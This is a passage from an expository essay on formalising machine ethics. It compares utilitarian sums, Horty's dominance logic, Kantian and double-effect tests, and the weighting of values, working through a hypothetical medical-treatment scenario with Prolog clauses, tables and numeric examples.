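The sum also leaves out the effects of general acceptance of a rule. If everyone knew that doctors gave uncertain cures, some patients might stop trusting doctors, and that harm would not be a consequence of any single treatment. Berreby and colleagues quote the philosopher John Hospers, who judged acts by the consequences of adopting the rule. Their clause instead adds up the consequences of separate acts, which gives the same result only if adopting the rule has no further effects.

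The code miscounts when two actions under a rule have the same total, because its first line records the rule and the number but not the action. If both actions total −5, the program stores one fact and counts −5 once. With totals of −5, −5 and +8, the true sum is −2 and all three actions should be impermissible, but the printed code gives +3 and permits them. Naming the action in `count` would fix this. The verdicts also depend on how the programmer groups actions under rules. If Alpha fell under a rule of its own, such as "treatments that kill more people than they cure", the sum would be −5 and Alpha would be impermissible.

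### When the outcome depends on other people

An act-utilitarian program needs one utility total for each action, which is hard to calculate when the result depends on chance or on what other people do at the same time. The philosopher John Horty, whose logic the hospital-robot project used, developed an act-utilitarian "ought" that needs no probabilities.

Horty built his act-utilitarian rule on a STIT logic, in which a *history* is one complete possible course of events. An action is a set of histories. By acting, an agent rules out some histories but does not settle which of the others will come about. Each history has a numerical value.

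In Horty's gambling example, an agent with $5 can keep it or stake it, ending up with $10 after a win and nothing after a loss. One older proposal was that agents ought to do whatever they do in the best possible history. The best history here is the one in which the agent gambles and wins, so on this proposal the agent ought to gamble, however unlikely a win is. *Session 10* (2019), a set of university course notes on Horty's logic, gives a loss a value of −20, which makes this advice look even worse.

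Horty compared actions by *dominance* instead. A *state* is one combination of choices by all the other agents. For actions K and K′, and with a finite number of actions to choose from, the definitions are:

- K′ weakly dominates K if, in every state, every history that K allows is at most as good as every history that K′ allows.
- K′ strongly dominates K if K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′.
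- An action is optimal if no other action strongly dominates it.
- An agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

Neither gambling nor keeping the money dominates the other, because winning is better than keeping the money and losing is worse. Both actions are therefore optimal, and the agent has no obligation either way. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, this is because the agent cannot guarantee the best outcome.

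Expected utility gives a more definite answer. If the chance of winning is p, gambling is worth 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p on average, and keeping the money is worth 5. The agent ought to gamble if p is above one half and refrain if p is below it. If a loss instead leaves the agent $20 in debt, gambling is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), which is better than keeping the money only if p is above five sixths. The dominance verdict is the same in all these cases because it ignores how likely a loss is and how much worse a loss is than keeping the money.

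#### Reasoning by cases

Dominance does give advice when an action is better whatever other people do. In an example from the course notes, a student can study or slack while an administrator decides whether the examiner will be harsh or lenient. Suppose the values are:

| | Harsh examiner | Lenient examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 4 | 8 |
| Slack | 1 | 6 |

Slacking with a lenient examiner (6) is better than studying with a harsh one (4), so not every history with studying is better than every history with slacking. But studying is better than slacking whichever examiner the student gets, so the student ought to study.

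This reasoning is valid only if the cases do not depend on the agent's choice. Another example of Horty's has "pass" and "fail" as the cases. Slacking is worth 6 with a pass and 2 with a fail, while studying is worth 4 and 0. Slacking is worth more in both cases, so reasoning by cases leads to the verdict that the student should slack. This is a mistake because it ignores that studying makes a pass more likely. In the course notes, which use made-up probabilities of 0.8 for passing after studying and 0.1 for passing after slacking, the expected utility is 3.2 for studying and 2.4 for slacking. Horty avoids the mistake by using only the simultaneous choices of other agents as cases, on the assumption that these choices are independent of one another.

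The definitions also apply to groups. Two hosts, Rick and Morty, can each invite guest A, invite guest B or invite nobody. The party is worth 10 if they invite different guests, 2 if both invite the same one, 1 if only one host invites somebody and 0 if neither does. Inviting nobody is dominated for each host, so each ought to invite somebody, but neither is obliged to invite a particular guest. As a group, they ought to see to it that both guests are invited. If both hosts invite A, each has met his individual obligation, but the group has not met its obligation. Several robots that each follow a dominance rule could fail in the same way unless they coordinate.

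#### What dominance misses

Dominance reasoning is little help in the medical scenario. Any of the three treatments may cure a single patient, kill them or leave them unchanged. No treatment dominates another, because a death under Gamma is worse than a cure under Alpha. Horty's rule therefore permits all three, ignoring trial data that a careful doctor would use. If a cure is worth +1 and a death −1, the expected values are −0.05 for Alpha, +0.05 for Beta and +0.20 for Gamma, so an expected-utility rule permits only Gamma.

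Dominance and expected utility don't conflict when the states are independent of the choice and every outcome has some chance of happening. Under those conditions, an action that strongly dominates another also has a higher expected utility. Expected utility can also settle cases where neither action dominates the other.

Dominance can also recommend too much when the agent doesn't know the facts. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) discusses puzzles in which another agent has placed a coin and hidden it. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing and refraining wins €5. The only optimal action is to bet on heads if the coin shows heads, and on tails if it shows tails. Either way the agent ought to bet, and can work this out without knowing which bet to make.

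In a second version, refraining also wins €10. Refraining is then the sensible choice, since it guarantees as much as a correct bet without the risk. But the original definition doesn't make refraining obligatory, because a correct bet is just as good.

The remedy is to compare each kind of action across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. In the second version, refraining wins €10 wherever the coin lies, while each bet wins €10 in one case and nothing in the other, so refraining dominates both bets and is obligatory. In the first version, no action dominates, so the agent is no longer obliged to bet.

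*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds the agent's beliefs, represented as probabilities. By its definition, an agent ought to bring something about if every action that maximises expected utility according to those beliefs would bring it about. In the paper's example, an anaesthetist gives a drug that is deadly unless the patient has an empty stomach. The patient ate an hour earlier, but the chart is wrong, and the patient dies. The anaesthetist caused the death, but ought to have given the drug if they had a justified belief that the chart was right.

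A machine's designers may want both verdicts, one to find out what went wrong and the other to decide whether the machine reasoned badly. The second requires a record of what the machine believed at the time.

### Can the rules justify sacrificing one person for others?

A total does not show who gains and who loses. Gamma, which kills 30 patients, and Delta, which kills none, both have a total of +20, so both rules give them the same verdict. Critics of utilitarianism object that a benefit to one person does not compensate another person for being killed.

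The standard example is a surgeon with five dying patients who need different organs and a healthy visitor who could supply them all. Killing the visitor has a total of 5 − 1 = +4. In Berreby and colleagues' program, sending the visitor home has a total of 0, because the surgeon does not cause the five deaths. The act-utilitarian rule therefore requires the killing, while the benefit-cost rule permits either choice. Both rules face the objection that they allow the killing, but it is more serious for act utilitarianism.

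Gamma is a milder version of the same case. Its patients took part in a trial and were not chosen for their organs, but 30 of the cures depend on 30 of the deaths. Act utilitarianism still requires the doctor to give Gamma when choosing among Alpha, Beta and Gamma.

One reply is that the surgeon's calculation is incomplete. People would avoid hospitals if surgeons behaved like this, some transplants would fail, and the surgeon might be wrong about the diagnosis. These are good reasons for real surgeons not to kill visitors, but they make the wrongness of the killing depend on side effects. Critics respond by imagining a case in which the killing stays secret and every transplant works. A more practical difficulty is that a program counts only the consequences that someone has entered or that it can derive, and a loss of public trust is much harder to model than a cured patient.

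Rule utilitarians reply that a rule allowing surgeons to kill visitors would be disastrous, even if a single killing did more good than harm. This works as a defence of the theory as stated but not of Berreby and colleagues' clause, which leaves out the effects of general adoption that make the rule disastrous. If every instance of the rule has a total of +4, the sum is positive and the program permits them all.

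Another reply is to change the theory of the good so that violating a right counts as bad. Berreby and colleagues take this approach, which they trace to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utilitarianism of rights". With the right to life as the only value, the totals for Alpha, Beta and Gamma are 60, 50 and 40, and act utilitarianism permits only Alpha, the treatment with the fewest deaths. But the surgeon's total is still 5 − 1 = +4. Giving a killing ten times the weight of a cure would forbid killing the visitor to save five patients, but not to save eleven. As long as the right is a quantity in the sum, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. To rule out the killing, the program needs a prohibition that applies before it adds anything up.

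Some utilitarians accept the verdict in the imaginary case. They point out that the five patients also have only one life each, and that refusing to act leaves four more people dead than acting would. They add that our horror at the killing comes from living in a world where such acts nearly always go wrong, so it is poor evidence about cases where they are certain not to.

That is a serious defence of the theory, but a weak argument for putting the bare rule into a machine. Some cases will look to a machine like the perfect transplant only because its information is incomplete. Berreby and colleagues' program, for example, permits Alpha if someone deletes the line about its deaths. Even a convinced act utilitarian could therefore want a robot to have a flat ban on killing, because they expect robots with the ban to do less harm.

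### Does the maximising rule demand too much?

The act-utilitarian rule makes every option except the best impermissible. Imagine a nurse who could spend evenings at a free clinic after work. Each evening brings the patients a benefit of 5. The first evening costs the nurse 2, and each further evening costs 1 more than the last, because the nurse gets more tired:

| Evening | Benefit to patients | Cost to nurse | Net gain |
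|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The nurse has a duty to work three extra evenings and may work a fourth. Staying at home on any of the first three is as impermissible as any other wrong act. Most people would call the extra evenings generous rather than obligatory. Including the agent's own welfare doesn't remove this problem. The table already includes the nurse's costs, and they end the obligation only when they are as large as the patients' benefits.

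The benefit-cost rule makes no such demand, but it permits too much. Limarga and colleagues mention someone who sees a drowning child and decides not to help. Walking past does not cause the drowning, so in Berreby and colleagues' program it would have a total of 0 and be permissible. Act utilitarianism correctly forbids walking past, as long as rescue is an option and does more good than harm.

An intermediate rule permits any option whose score is close enough to the best. If k is the largest acceptable shortfall, the selection function is:

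f(A) = {a in A : g(a) ≥ g(b) − k for every b in A}

With k = 0, this is the act-utilitarian rule. With k = 6, the nurse, whose best plan has a total of +6, may stay at home every evening. The allowance is a problem because it applies even when the agent could do better without any sacrifice. With k = 15, a doctor may give Beta instead of Gamma and lose 15 more lives for no reason.

A more precise reply is to give extra weight to the agent's own sacrifices. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed a permission of this general kind. If the nurse's sacrifices count double, the first evening's sacrifice counts as 4 against a benefit of 5, so that evening remains a duty. The second evening's sacrifice counts as 6, so the nurse may refuse it. This permission does not let the doctor choose Beta, because Gamma is no harder to give. The approach fits ordinary judgements better, but it requires choosing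 a multiplier.

Other utilitarians distinguish between whether an act is wrong and whether the person deserves blame for it. On this view, the nurse who stays at home falls short of the best, but criticising someone who already works hard would do no good. They often add that the rule is a standard for judging acts, not a procedure for making decisions. A programmer can keep that distinction, since Berreby and colleagues' framework only assesses actions and leaves open what the agent does with the result. But a robot that simply carries out whatever the clause permits is using the standard as a decision procedure.

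The demands also fall on different people when the agent is a machine. A care robot does not get tired, so it has no sacrifices of its own to weigh, but it may have access to its owner's money and time. A maximising rule could require it to donate the owner's savings if that were among its options. In practice, designers keep such demands reasonable largely by choosing a short list of options before the machine applies the rule. The doctor in the medical scenario has only three options, and Limarga and colleagues' robot chooses only among plans that reach a goal someone has already judged acceptable.

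## How are duties, prohibitions and the doctrine of double effect formalised?

Because a large enough benefit can outweigh a right in a total, some tests limit the total or replace it. Berreby and colleagues encode five such tests, with these verdicts on the doctor's three experimental treatments:

| Test | An action is impermissible if | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely harmful | it has a bad consequence and no good one | permissible | permissible | permissible |
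| Least bad | its worst consequence is worse than that of another action | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Ban on killing | it causes a killing | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Kant's formula of humanity | it causes an event that involves people and is not its aim | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, a bad consequence leads to a good one, or its total is negative | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |

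### Tests that ignore the total

All three treatments cure somebody, so none is purely harmful. The purely harmful test is very weak. Any action that fails it also fails the benefit-cost rule, because harms with no benefits always add up to less than zero. But the purely harmful test needs no weights, only a list of which events are good and which are bad.

The least-bad test compares actions by their single worst consequence. The worst consequence is 20 deaths for Alpha, 25 for Beta and 30 for Gamma, so only Alpha passes, although it kills more patients than it cures. Berreby and colleagues recommend the test for decisions under uncertainty, where a cautious agent assumes each action will turn out as badly as it can. But for a single patient, the worst possible result of every treatment is death, so a cautious doctor would have no reason to prefer Alpha. Alpha does best here because the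 program treats its 20 deaths as one event. If the programmer entered each death separately, the worst consequence of every treatment would be one death, and all three would pass.

The clause can also permit a harmful action when a harmless alternative exists. Suppose the programmer adds "give no treatment" and lists no effects for it. The program then has no worst consequence to compare with Alpha's, so Alpha remains permissible, even though giving no treatment would avoid all 20 deaths.

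The ban on killing is an example of a code of conduct, a set of rules for a profession or group. In simplified form, it is:

```
impermissible(conduct, Action) :- consequence(Action, kill(Number, Group)).
```

This rule forbids a surgeon to kill a healthy visitor for organs, however many patients would benefit. But it has no condition about intention or numbers, so it would also forbid a vaccination campaign that saved thousands of people and killed one. Few people who accept "thou shalt not kill" think it rules out such a campaign. Kant's formula and the doctrine of double effect offer ways to distinguish wrongful harms from others.

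### Kant's formula of humanity

The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. Berreby and colleagues' version is:

```
impermissible(kant, Action) :-
    consequence(Action, Event), involves_people(Event), not aim(Action, Event).
```

Every treatment fails because the deaths involve people and are not part of the doctor's stated aim, which is to cure. Every treatment would fail even if nobody died, because the program also records "leaving patients unchanged" as an event that involves people. A drug that cured 99 patients and did nothing for the hundredth would therefore be impermissible.

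This doesn't capture "merely as a means". The hundredth patient is no better off, but the doctor has not used that patient for anything. The clause has no condition about means, since it doesn't require that an event help to bring about the aim. It also permits some obvious wrongs, because it counts aiming at an event that affects someone as treating that person as an end. If a murderer's only aim is the victim's death, and the death is the only event that involves anyone, the clause permits the murder.

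*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) defines both halves of this formulation. Its models list each action's goals and record whether an event affects a person positively or negatively. The paper uses the "but for" test of causation.

- An action treats a person *as an end* if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively.
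- On the narrow reading, an action treats a person *as a means* if it causes something that affects the person and helps to cause a goal.
- On the broad reading, it treats a person as a means if any of its direct consequences affects them.
- An action is permissible if it treats everyone whom it treats as a means as an end too.

The murder now fails, because its goal affects the victim negatively. In the medical scenario, suppose that the goal is to cure and that only the outcomes affect the patients. The narrow reading forbids Gamma, because 30 deaths make 30 cures possible and those cures do not benefit the patients who die. It permits Alpha and Beta, where the deaths do not contribute to any cure. The broad reading forbids all three because of the deaths. Patients left unchanged make no difference on either reading, because nothing has affected them.

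Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that the narrow reading is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "means". They think the broad reading may be closer to what some people expect of Kantian ethics, and they leave the choice to the modeller.

The verdicts depend heavily on what the modeller enters as a benefit. In one example, Bob wants to kill himself to escape pain. In the model, death is the goal and does not benefit Bob, so the suicide is impermissible. Amputating his leg to save his life is permissible, because he benefits from surviving. If the modeller instead made relief from pain the goal and counted it as a benefit to Bob, the suicide would be permissible too. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects that this approach rests on an informal and subjective notion of how people are affected. The objection is fair, though any program that rates outcomes has the same difficulty.

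### Double effect, condition by condition

In the version of the doctrine of double effect that Berreby and colleagues use, an action with both good and bad effects is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is good or neutral in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not a means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

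The program checks conditions 2 and 3 with a single clause, which forbids an action if one of its bad consequences leads to a good one. Berreby and colleagues justify this on the grounds that using something as a means is equivalent to intending it. For condition 4, they reuse the benefit-cost rule.

| Condition | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bad in itself | pass | pass | pass |
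| Harm neither intended nor a means | pass | pass | fail: 30 deaths supply the transplants |
| Proportion | fail: total −5 | pass: total +5 | pass: total +20 |

Only Beta passes all the conditions. Gamma has a much better total but fails the clause about means, which does not depend on totals. The surgeon who kills a visitor fails for the same reason, even if the killing would save a thousand patients.

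The proportion condition, by contrast, depends on the theory of the good. When Berreby and colleagues replaced helpfulness with a right to life, Alpha's total became positive, and the doctrine permitted Alpha. The verdicts of the other four tests in the opening table did not change.

Proportion is hard to define even when everyone agrees which effects are good. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, describe a military drone whose mission is to destroy a missile launcher. A missile is already heading for a supply shed near civilians. If the drone continues its mission, the civilians come to harm, but the drone survives, completes the mission and protects an important factory. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. They then try two criteria:

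- Each harm must be proportionate to at least one benefit. The mission passes because of the factory.
- Each benefit must have at least one harm that is proportionate to it. The mission fails because of the drone.

Under the second criterion, oddly, saving the drone as well as the factory makes the mission harder to justify. But both criteria are possible readings of "the harms are proportionate to the benefits", and a programmer has to choose one.

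The drone could instead fly into the missile's path and protect the civilians. The doctrine forbids this, because the drone's destruction would be a bad effect and the means of saving them. Bonnemains and colleagues reasonably ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk. We could easily fix this by applying the condition about means only to harms to people, but the traditional wording covers any bad effect.

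### Representing intention explicitly

Berreby and colleagues' causal clause detects harms that serve as means, but not harms that the agent wants for their own sake. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only that car violates the doctrine. A purely causal test gives both cars the same verdict because the events are the same.

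Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore use a logic with operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention. An action complies with their version of the doctrine if:

- it is not forbidden
- its net utility is greater than some positive threshold
- the agent intends at least one good effect
- the agent intends no bad effect
- no bad effect is a means to a good one.

They also describe a condition that the agent would rather not have to act, but leave it out of the formal version because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

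Their test for means removes every statement about the people and objects involved in the harm and then checks whether the good effect still occurs. They tried it on two trolley cases with two people on the main track. When the agent diverts the trolley towards a third person, the two survive whether or not that person is there, so the death is a side effect. When the agent pushes the third person in front of the trolley, the two would die without that person, so the harm is a means.

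Removing the whole person avoids misclassifying the death in the pushing case. The victim's body stops the trolley, so the others would be safe even if the victim survived the collision, and a test that removed only the death would classify it as a side effect. But removing the person can also remove too much, as when a drug makes a patient sick and later cures them. Without the patient there is no cure, so the sickness counts as a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition becomes unintuitive when the harm and the benefit involve the same things.

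The two trolley cases differed only on the condition about means. In both, the program derived an intention to save the two people from a stated obligation to save them, and found no bad intention. The intention operator therefore did nothing to separate diverting from pushing. It matters in cases like the two cars, and Berreby and colleagues could handle many of those with one more clause, since their program already lists aims for the Kantian rule:

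```
impermissible(dde, Action) :- aim(Action, Event), bad(Event).
```

Either approach requires finding out what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that utilities are not enough, because an agent may value something highly without intending it. Most people would love to win a million dollars, for example, but don't intend to. A planning program has an explicit goal, which shows what it intends. A system that reveals only its inputs and outputs can at best report its own intentions, and it may be impossible to tell whether the report is honest.

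Both formalisations also forbid some harms that happen to have good results. Suppose the deaths Beta causes lead to an inquiry that makes later treatments safer. Because a bad event now leads to a good one, both formalisations forbid Beta, even if the doctor never thought of an inquiry. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows a harm to cause a good effect as long as the agent does not intend the harm. It gives a better answer here, but only a program that represents intention separately from causation can apply it.

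### Duties and harms in whole plans

Some definitions apply to a whole plan instead of a single action. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, give each action and each fact a number u, which is negative if the action or fact is bad. For a plan π = ⟨a₀, …, aₙ₋₁⟩, they define two principles:

- *Deontology:* π is permissible if and only if u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action aᵢ in it.
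- *Do no harm:* π is permissible if and only if every bad fact in its final state would still be true after skipping any subset of its actions.

The deontological principle, which a later paper calls act-deontology, ignores consequences. It permits pulling the trolley lever and forbids pushing a man off a footbridge, but only because the modellers gave pulling a value of 0 and pushing a value of −1. The program cannot derive this difference itself. Bonnemains and colleagues point out that such values are hard to assign, since reporting a criminal and reporting someone in 1945 may deserve different judgements. In the medical scenario, the principle permits all three treatments if giving a drug is neutral in itself.

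The do-no-harm principle forbids both pulling and pushing, because skipping either action would prevent a death. It also forbids all three treatments. It always permits doing nothing, since an empty plan has no actions to skip.

The words "any subset" matter because comparing the plan only with doing nothing, or only with skipping a single action, would miss some harms. Suppose a robot relieves a patient's pain and then does something that brings it back. The patient ends up no worse than if the robot had done nothing, but skipping only the second action would have left the patient free of pain, so the plan does harm. Or suppose a robot gives two doses of poison, each fatal on its own. Skipping one dose makes no difference, but skipping both saves the victim, so the principle correctly forbids the plan.

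*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler definition. A plan causes a bad fact if the fact is true at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. This is easier to compute, but it makes an agent responsible for a harm that would have happened anyway. It also covers only direct effects, so pulling the trolley lever is forbidden only if the modeller lists the death as a direct effect of pulling, as Krarup and colleagues do.

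### Deriving principles from reasons

The tests so far take a duty or a list of bad actions as given. Hooker and Kim try to derive duties from what it means to act for a reason. They treat the human programmer as the agent, so the machine's rules have to be ones that a person could ethically give it. Their argument has three steps:

1. An action, unlike a reflex, has reasons. It follows an action plan of the form "if reasons C apply, do A".
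2. Whether reasons justify an action does not depend on who has them. If C justifies A for me, it justifies A for everyone to whom C applies.
3. My plan is therefore incoherent if my reasons would no longer hold once everyone acted on them.

This gives the *generalisation principle*. A plan passes only if:

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x ( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )

P means "it is physically possible that", and ⇒ means "takes as sufficient reason for". The agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still applied and the agent still carried it out. The watch thief's plan fails this test because shops would lock up their watches if everyone adopted it.

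The verdict depends on describing the agent's reasons correctly, so Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is still true of the agent's reasoning. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren to get through heavy traffic to a meeting with the boss. Described that narrowly, the plan seems to pass the generalisation test, because few drivers are ever in that exact situation. But if the driver would also use the siren to collect children from day care, the real reason is just that being on time is important. If every ambulance driver acted on that reason, the city would stop the practice.

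Their *autonomy principle* forbids plans that interfere with other people's ethical action plans. In a later version, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, say that agent a's plan is consistent with agent b's plan, "if C′ then A′", when:

◇P( A(a) ∧ A′(b) ) ∨ ◇¬P( C(a) ∧ C′(b) )

That is, the agent a can rationally believe either that both actions are possible together or that the two sets of reasons can never apply together. This explains why we may pull a pedestrian out of the path of an unseen car. The pedestrian planned to cross if no cars were coming, so the rescue doesn't conflict with that plan. Informed consent works similarly, because patients who accept a drug's risks have made their own plans conditional on those risks. None of Berreby and colleagues' five tests includes consent, although it would greatly affect most people's opinion of the doctor.

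The autonomy principle is not sensitive to probability. Kim and colleagues consider a driver who can brake for a pedestrian but may then be hit by the car behind. Braking satisfies the principle because the driver can rationally believe that a crash might not happen, even if one is likely. Not braking violates it because it would certainly injure the pedestrian. The driver must therefore brake, even if the vehicle behind is a full bus that is very likely to crash.

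The generalisation principle can also forbid harmless plans, such as going to the gym at six in the morning because it is empty then, since it would not be empty if everyone with that reason came too. And it can miss failures to help, since a world in which nobody helps strangers is unpleasant but possible. Kant argued that nobody could rationally want such a world. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* represents this argument separately from the test for self-defeating plans, so it can distinguish strict duties from more flexible ones. Hooker and Kim rely on their utilitarian principle to cover failures to help.

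### Can machine ethics do without intuitions?

Hooker and Kim developed these principles as an alternative to a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, which learns from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. They argue that an intuition is not an argument, that irrelevant details can change people's intuitions, and that a system trained on ethicists' opinions has no guidance where ethicists disagree. They also doubt that ethicists' intuitions are better than anyone else's. They originally supported this with indirect evidence about whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs. Kim and colleagues cite more direct studies, including one in which the order of questions affected professional philosophers' moral judgements.

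In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable. The Andersons follow expert opinion in holding that telling a supervisor would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that it would not, because the patient's possible wish to keep the supervisor from knowing is a preference, not an action plan, and telling the supervisor does not stop the patient from doing anything. Since they assume that telling the supervisor produces more utility, their principles favour it.

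The best reply is that Hooker and Kim still rely on intuitions, but in different places. They leave "interference" undefined because they think it is clear enough for practical purposes, and a human has to decide which description of an agent's reasons is right. Kim and colleagues say they do not defend their choice of principles, and they concede that someone could argue for maximising the welfare of the worst-off person instead of total welfare. The coherence of an agent's reasons does not obviously settle that choice, and philosophers usually argue about it by asking which principle gives more believable verdicts in particular cases.

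A critic can use the medication case against Hooker and Kim in the same way. Many people would say that a patient's autonomy includes control over who knows about their treatment. If it does, the verdict is evidence that Hooker and Kim's definition is too narrow. They could dismiss that judgement about autonomy as another unreliable intuition, but they would then have little left to test the definition against.

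Some intuitions are more stable than others. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a large study of moral dilemmas in which people's choices fitted the doctrine of double effect regardless of their background or the order of the questions. This is a reason to check each judgement for bias instead of excluding them all, though it doesn't prove the doctrine right, since people can share a mistake. Hooker and Kim's requirement that reasons be consistent is still useful, because it can expose a driver who makes an exception for themselves, even when the exception feels justified.

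## Where do the values, weights and probabilities come from?

A person has to supply most of the values, weights and probabilities. Every weight in the medical scenario is 1, but Berreby and colleagues' framework allows other weights, and these can change which treatment the doctor may give.

### Weighting people and values

The programmer chooses the group and value weights that go into an event's total. Berreby and colleagues suggest that saving children may matter more than saving adults, and that harming healthy people may matter more than harming declining patients. Among values, the right to life might have more weight than the right to property. Suppose children have a weight of 2, adults 1 and the right to life 10. Saving three children adds 3 × 2 × 10 = 60, while saving five adults adds 5 × 1 × 10 = 50, so a program that can save only one group saves the children.

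The printed code for the medical scenario works only because all the group weights are equal. One line assigns every group's weight to every event, without checking which group the event affects. If Gamma's patients had a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, the program would count Alpha's 15 cures once at weight 1 and again at weight 2, for a total of 45. To use unequal weights, a programmer has to tie each weight to the events that affect its group.

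A utilitarian may not be able to use unequal weights. Limarga and colleagues list impartiality among the defining features of utilitarianism, usually summarised as "everybody counts for one, and nobody for more than one". Whether a group weight breaks this rule depends on what the weight represents. A child whose life is saved usually gains more years than an adult does. If the weight of 2 represents those extra years, the program still counts equal gains equally. But then the program should drop the weight when it compares headaches, because a child gains no more than an adult from an hour without one. If the child's headache also counts double, the program favours children as such, which is not impartial in the utilitarian sense.

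Some philosophers give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. It is impartial in one way, since anyone in the same position gets the same weight, but it is not utilitarian, because it does not maximise total welfare. The suggestion about declining patients would instead give less weight to people who are badly off, and an impartial programmer could defend it only on the grounds that these patients have less to lose.

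An essay on the website Reducing Suffering defends unequal weights across species. It argues that moral standing should be a continuous scale, because any sharp threshold would give two nearly identical creatures very different standing. Creatures with stronger preferences would count for more, so humans would count for more than mice, and mice for more than bacteria. The weights would still be impartial if equally strong preferences always counted equally, but setting them would require measuring how strong a mouse's preferences are.

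Programmers can also rank people instead of weighting them. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes a system that sorts values into layers, where any difference in a higher layer overrides everything below it. In its example, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could take some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it is good for Hal's life but bad for Carla's life and her property rights. Given the same facts, a "selfish" Hal puts only his own life in the top layer and takes the insulin, while an "egalitarian" Hal puts both lives there, where they cancel out, and leaves the insulin because of Carla's property rights.

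### How the theory of the good can reverse a verdict

Act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha when a right to life replaces helpfulness, because the patients whom a treatment leaves unchanged then count as a good result. The table compares these two theories of the good with a third, in which only deaths count:

| What counts | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Benefit-cost permits | Act utilitarianism permits |
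|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures are good, deaths are bad | −5 | +5 | +20 | Beta, Gamma | Gamma |
| Cures and unchanged patients are good, deaths are bad | 60 | 50 | 40 | all three | Alpha |
| Only deaths count | −20 | −25 | −30 | nothing | Alpha |

The totals in the middle row depend only on the number of deaths. If d of the 100 patients die, the other 100 − d count as good, and the total is 100 − 2d. Curing a patient adds no more than leaving them ill, so a treatment that did nothing would score 100, while one that cured 99 patients and killed one would score 98. With these values, the benefit-cost rule also permits any treatment that kills no more than half the patients.

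If the unchanged patients were neutral, the totals would return to −5, +5 and +20. The bottom row quantifies a right differently: violations are bad, but the absence of a violation isn't a benefit. This ranks the treatments in the same order as the middle row, but the benefit-cost rule forbids all of them.

Under the right to life, what act utilitarianism permits depends even on how the programmer describes doing nothing. If the programmer enters "give no treatment" as an event that leaves 100 patients unchanged, its total is 100 and it is the only permitted action. If the programmer lists it without any effects, its total is 0 and Alpha is still the best option.

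### How bad is a death compared with a cure?

The original totals subtract as much for a death as they add for a cure. But the disease is described only as hard to live with, so a cure would probably not save the lives of most of these patients. Many people would rather stay ill than take an even chance of being cured or killed. If a cure has a weight of 1 and a death has a weight of w, the totals are 15 − 20w for Alpha, 30 − 25w for Beta and 50 − 30w for Gamma.

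| w | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Benefit-cost permits | Act utilitarianism permits | Act utilitarianism if "no treatment" is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 17.5 | 35 | all three | Gamma | Gamma |
| 1 | −5 | 5 | 20 | Beta, Gamma | Gamma | Gamma |
| 1.5 | −15 | −7.5 | 5 | Gamma | Gamma | Gamma |
| 2 | −25 | −20 | −10 | none of them | Gamma | no treatment |
| 4 | −65 | −70 | −70 | none of them | Alpha | no treatment |

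The benefit-cost rule permits Alpha up to w = 0.75, Beta up to 1.2 and Gamma up to 5/3 (about 1.67). Above 5/3, it forbids all three.

Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma when w is below 3.5, and only Alpha, which kills the fewest patients, when w is above 3.5. At 3.5, Gamma and Alpha tie at −55. Beta is never the best option, because it beats Alpha only when w is below 3, where Gamma is better than both.

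When w is between 5/3 and 3.5, act utilitarianism therefore requires a treatment that does more harm than good. Adding the option "no treatment", with a total of 0, fixes this. Gamma is then best when w is below 5/3, and "no treatment" is best when w is above it. Alpha is no longer best for any w, because its total is positive only when w is below 0.75, and Gamma's total is higher there. The benefit-cost rule, as coded, permits "no treatment" whatever w is.

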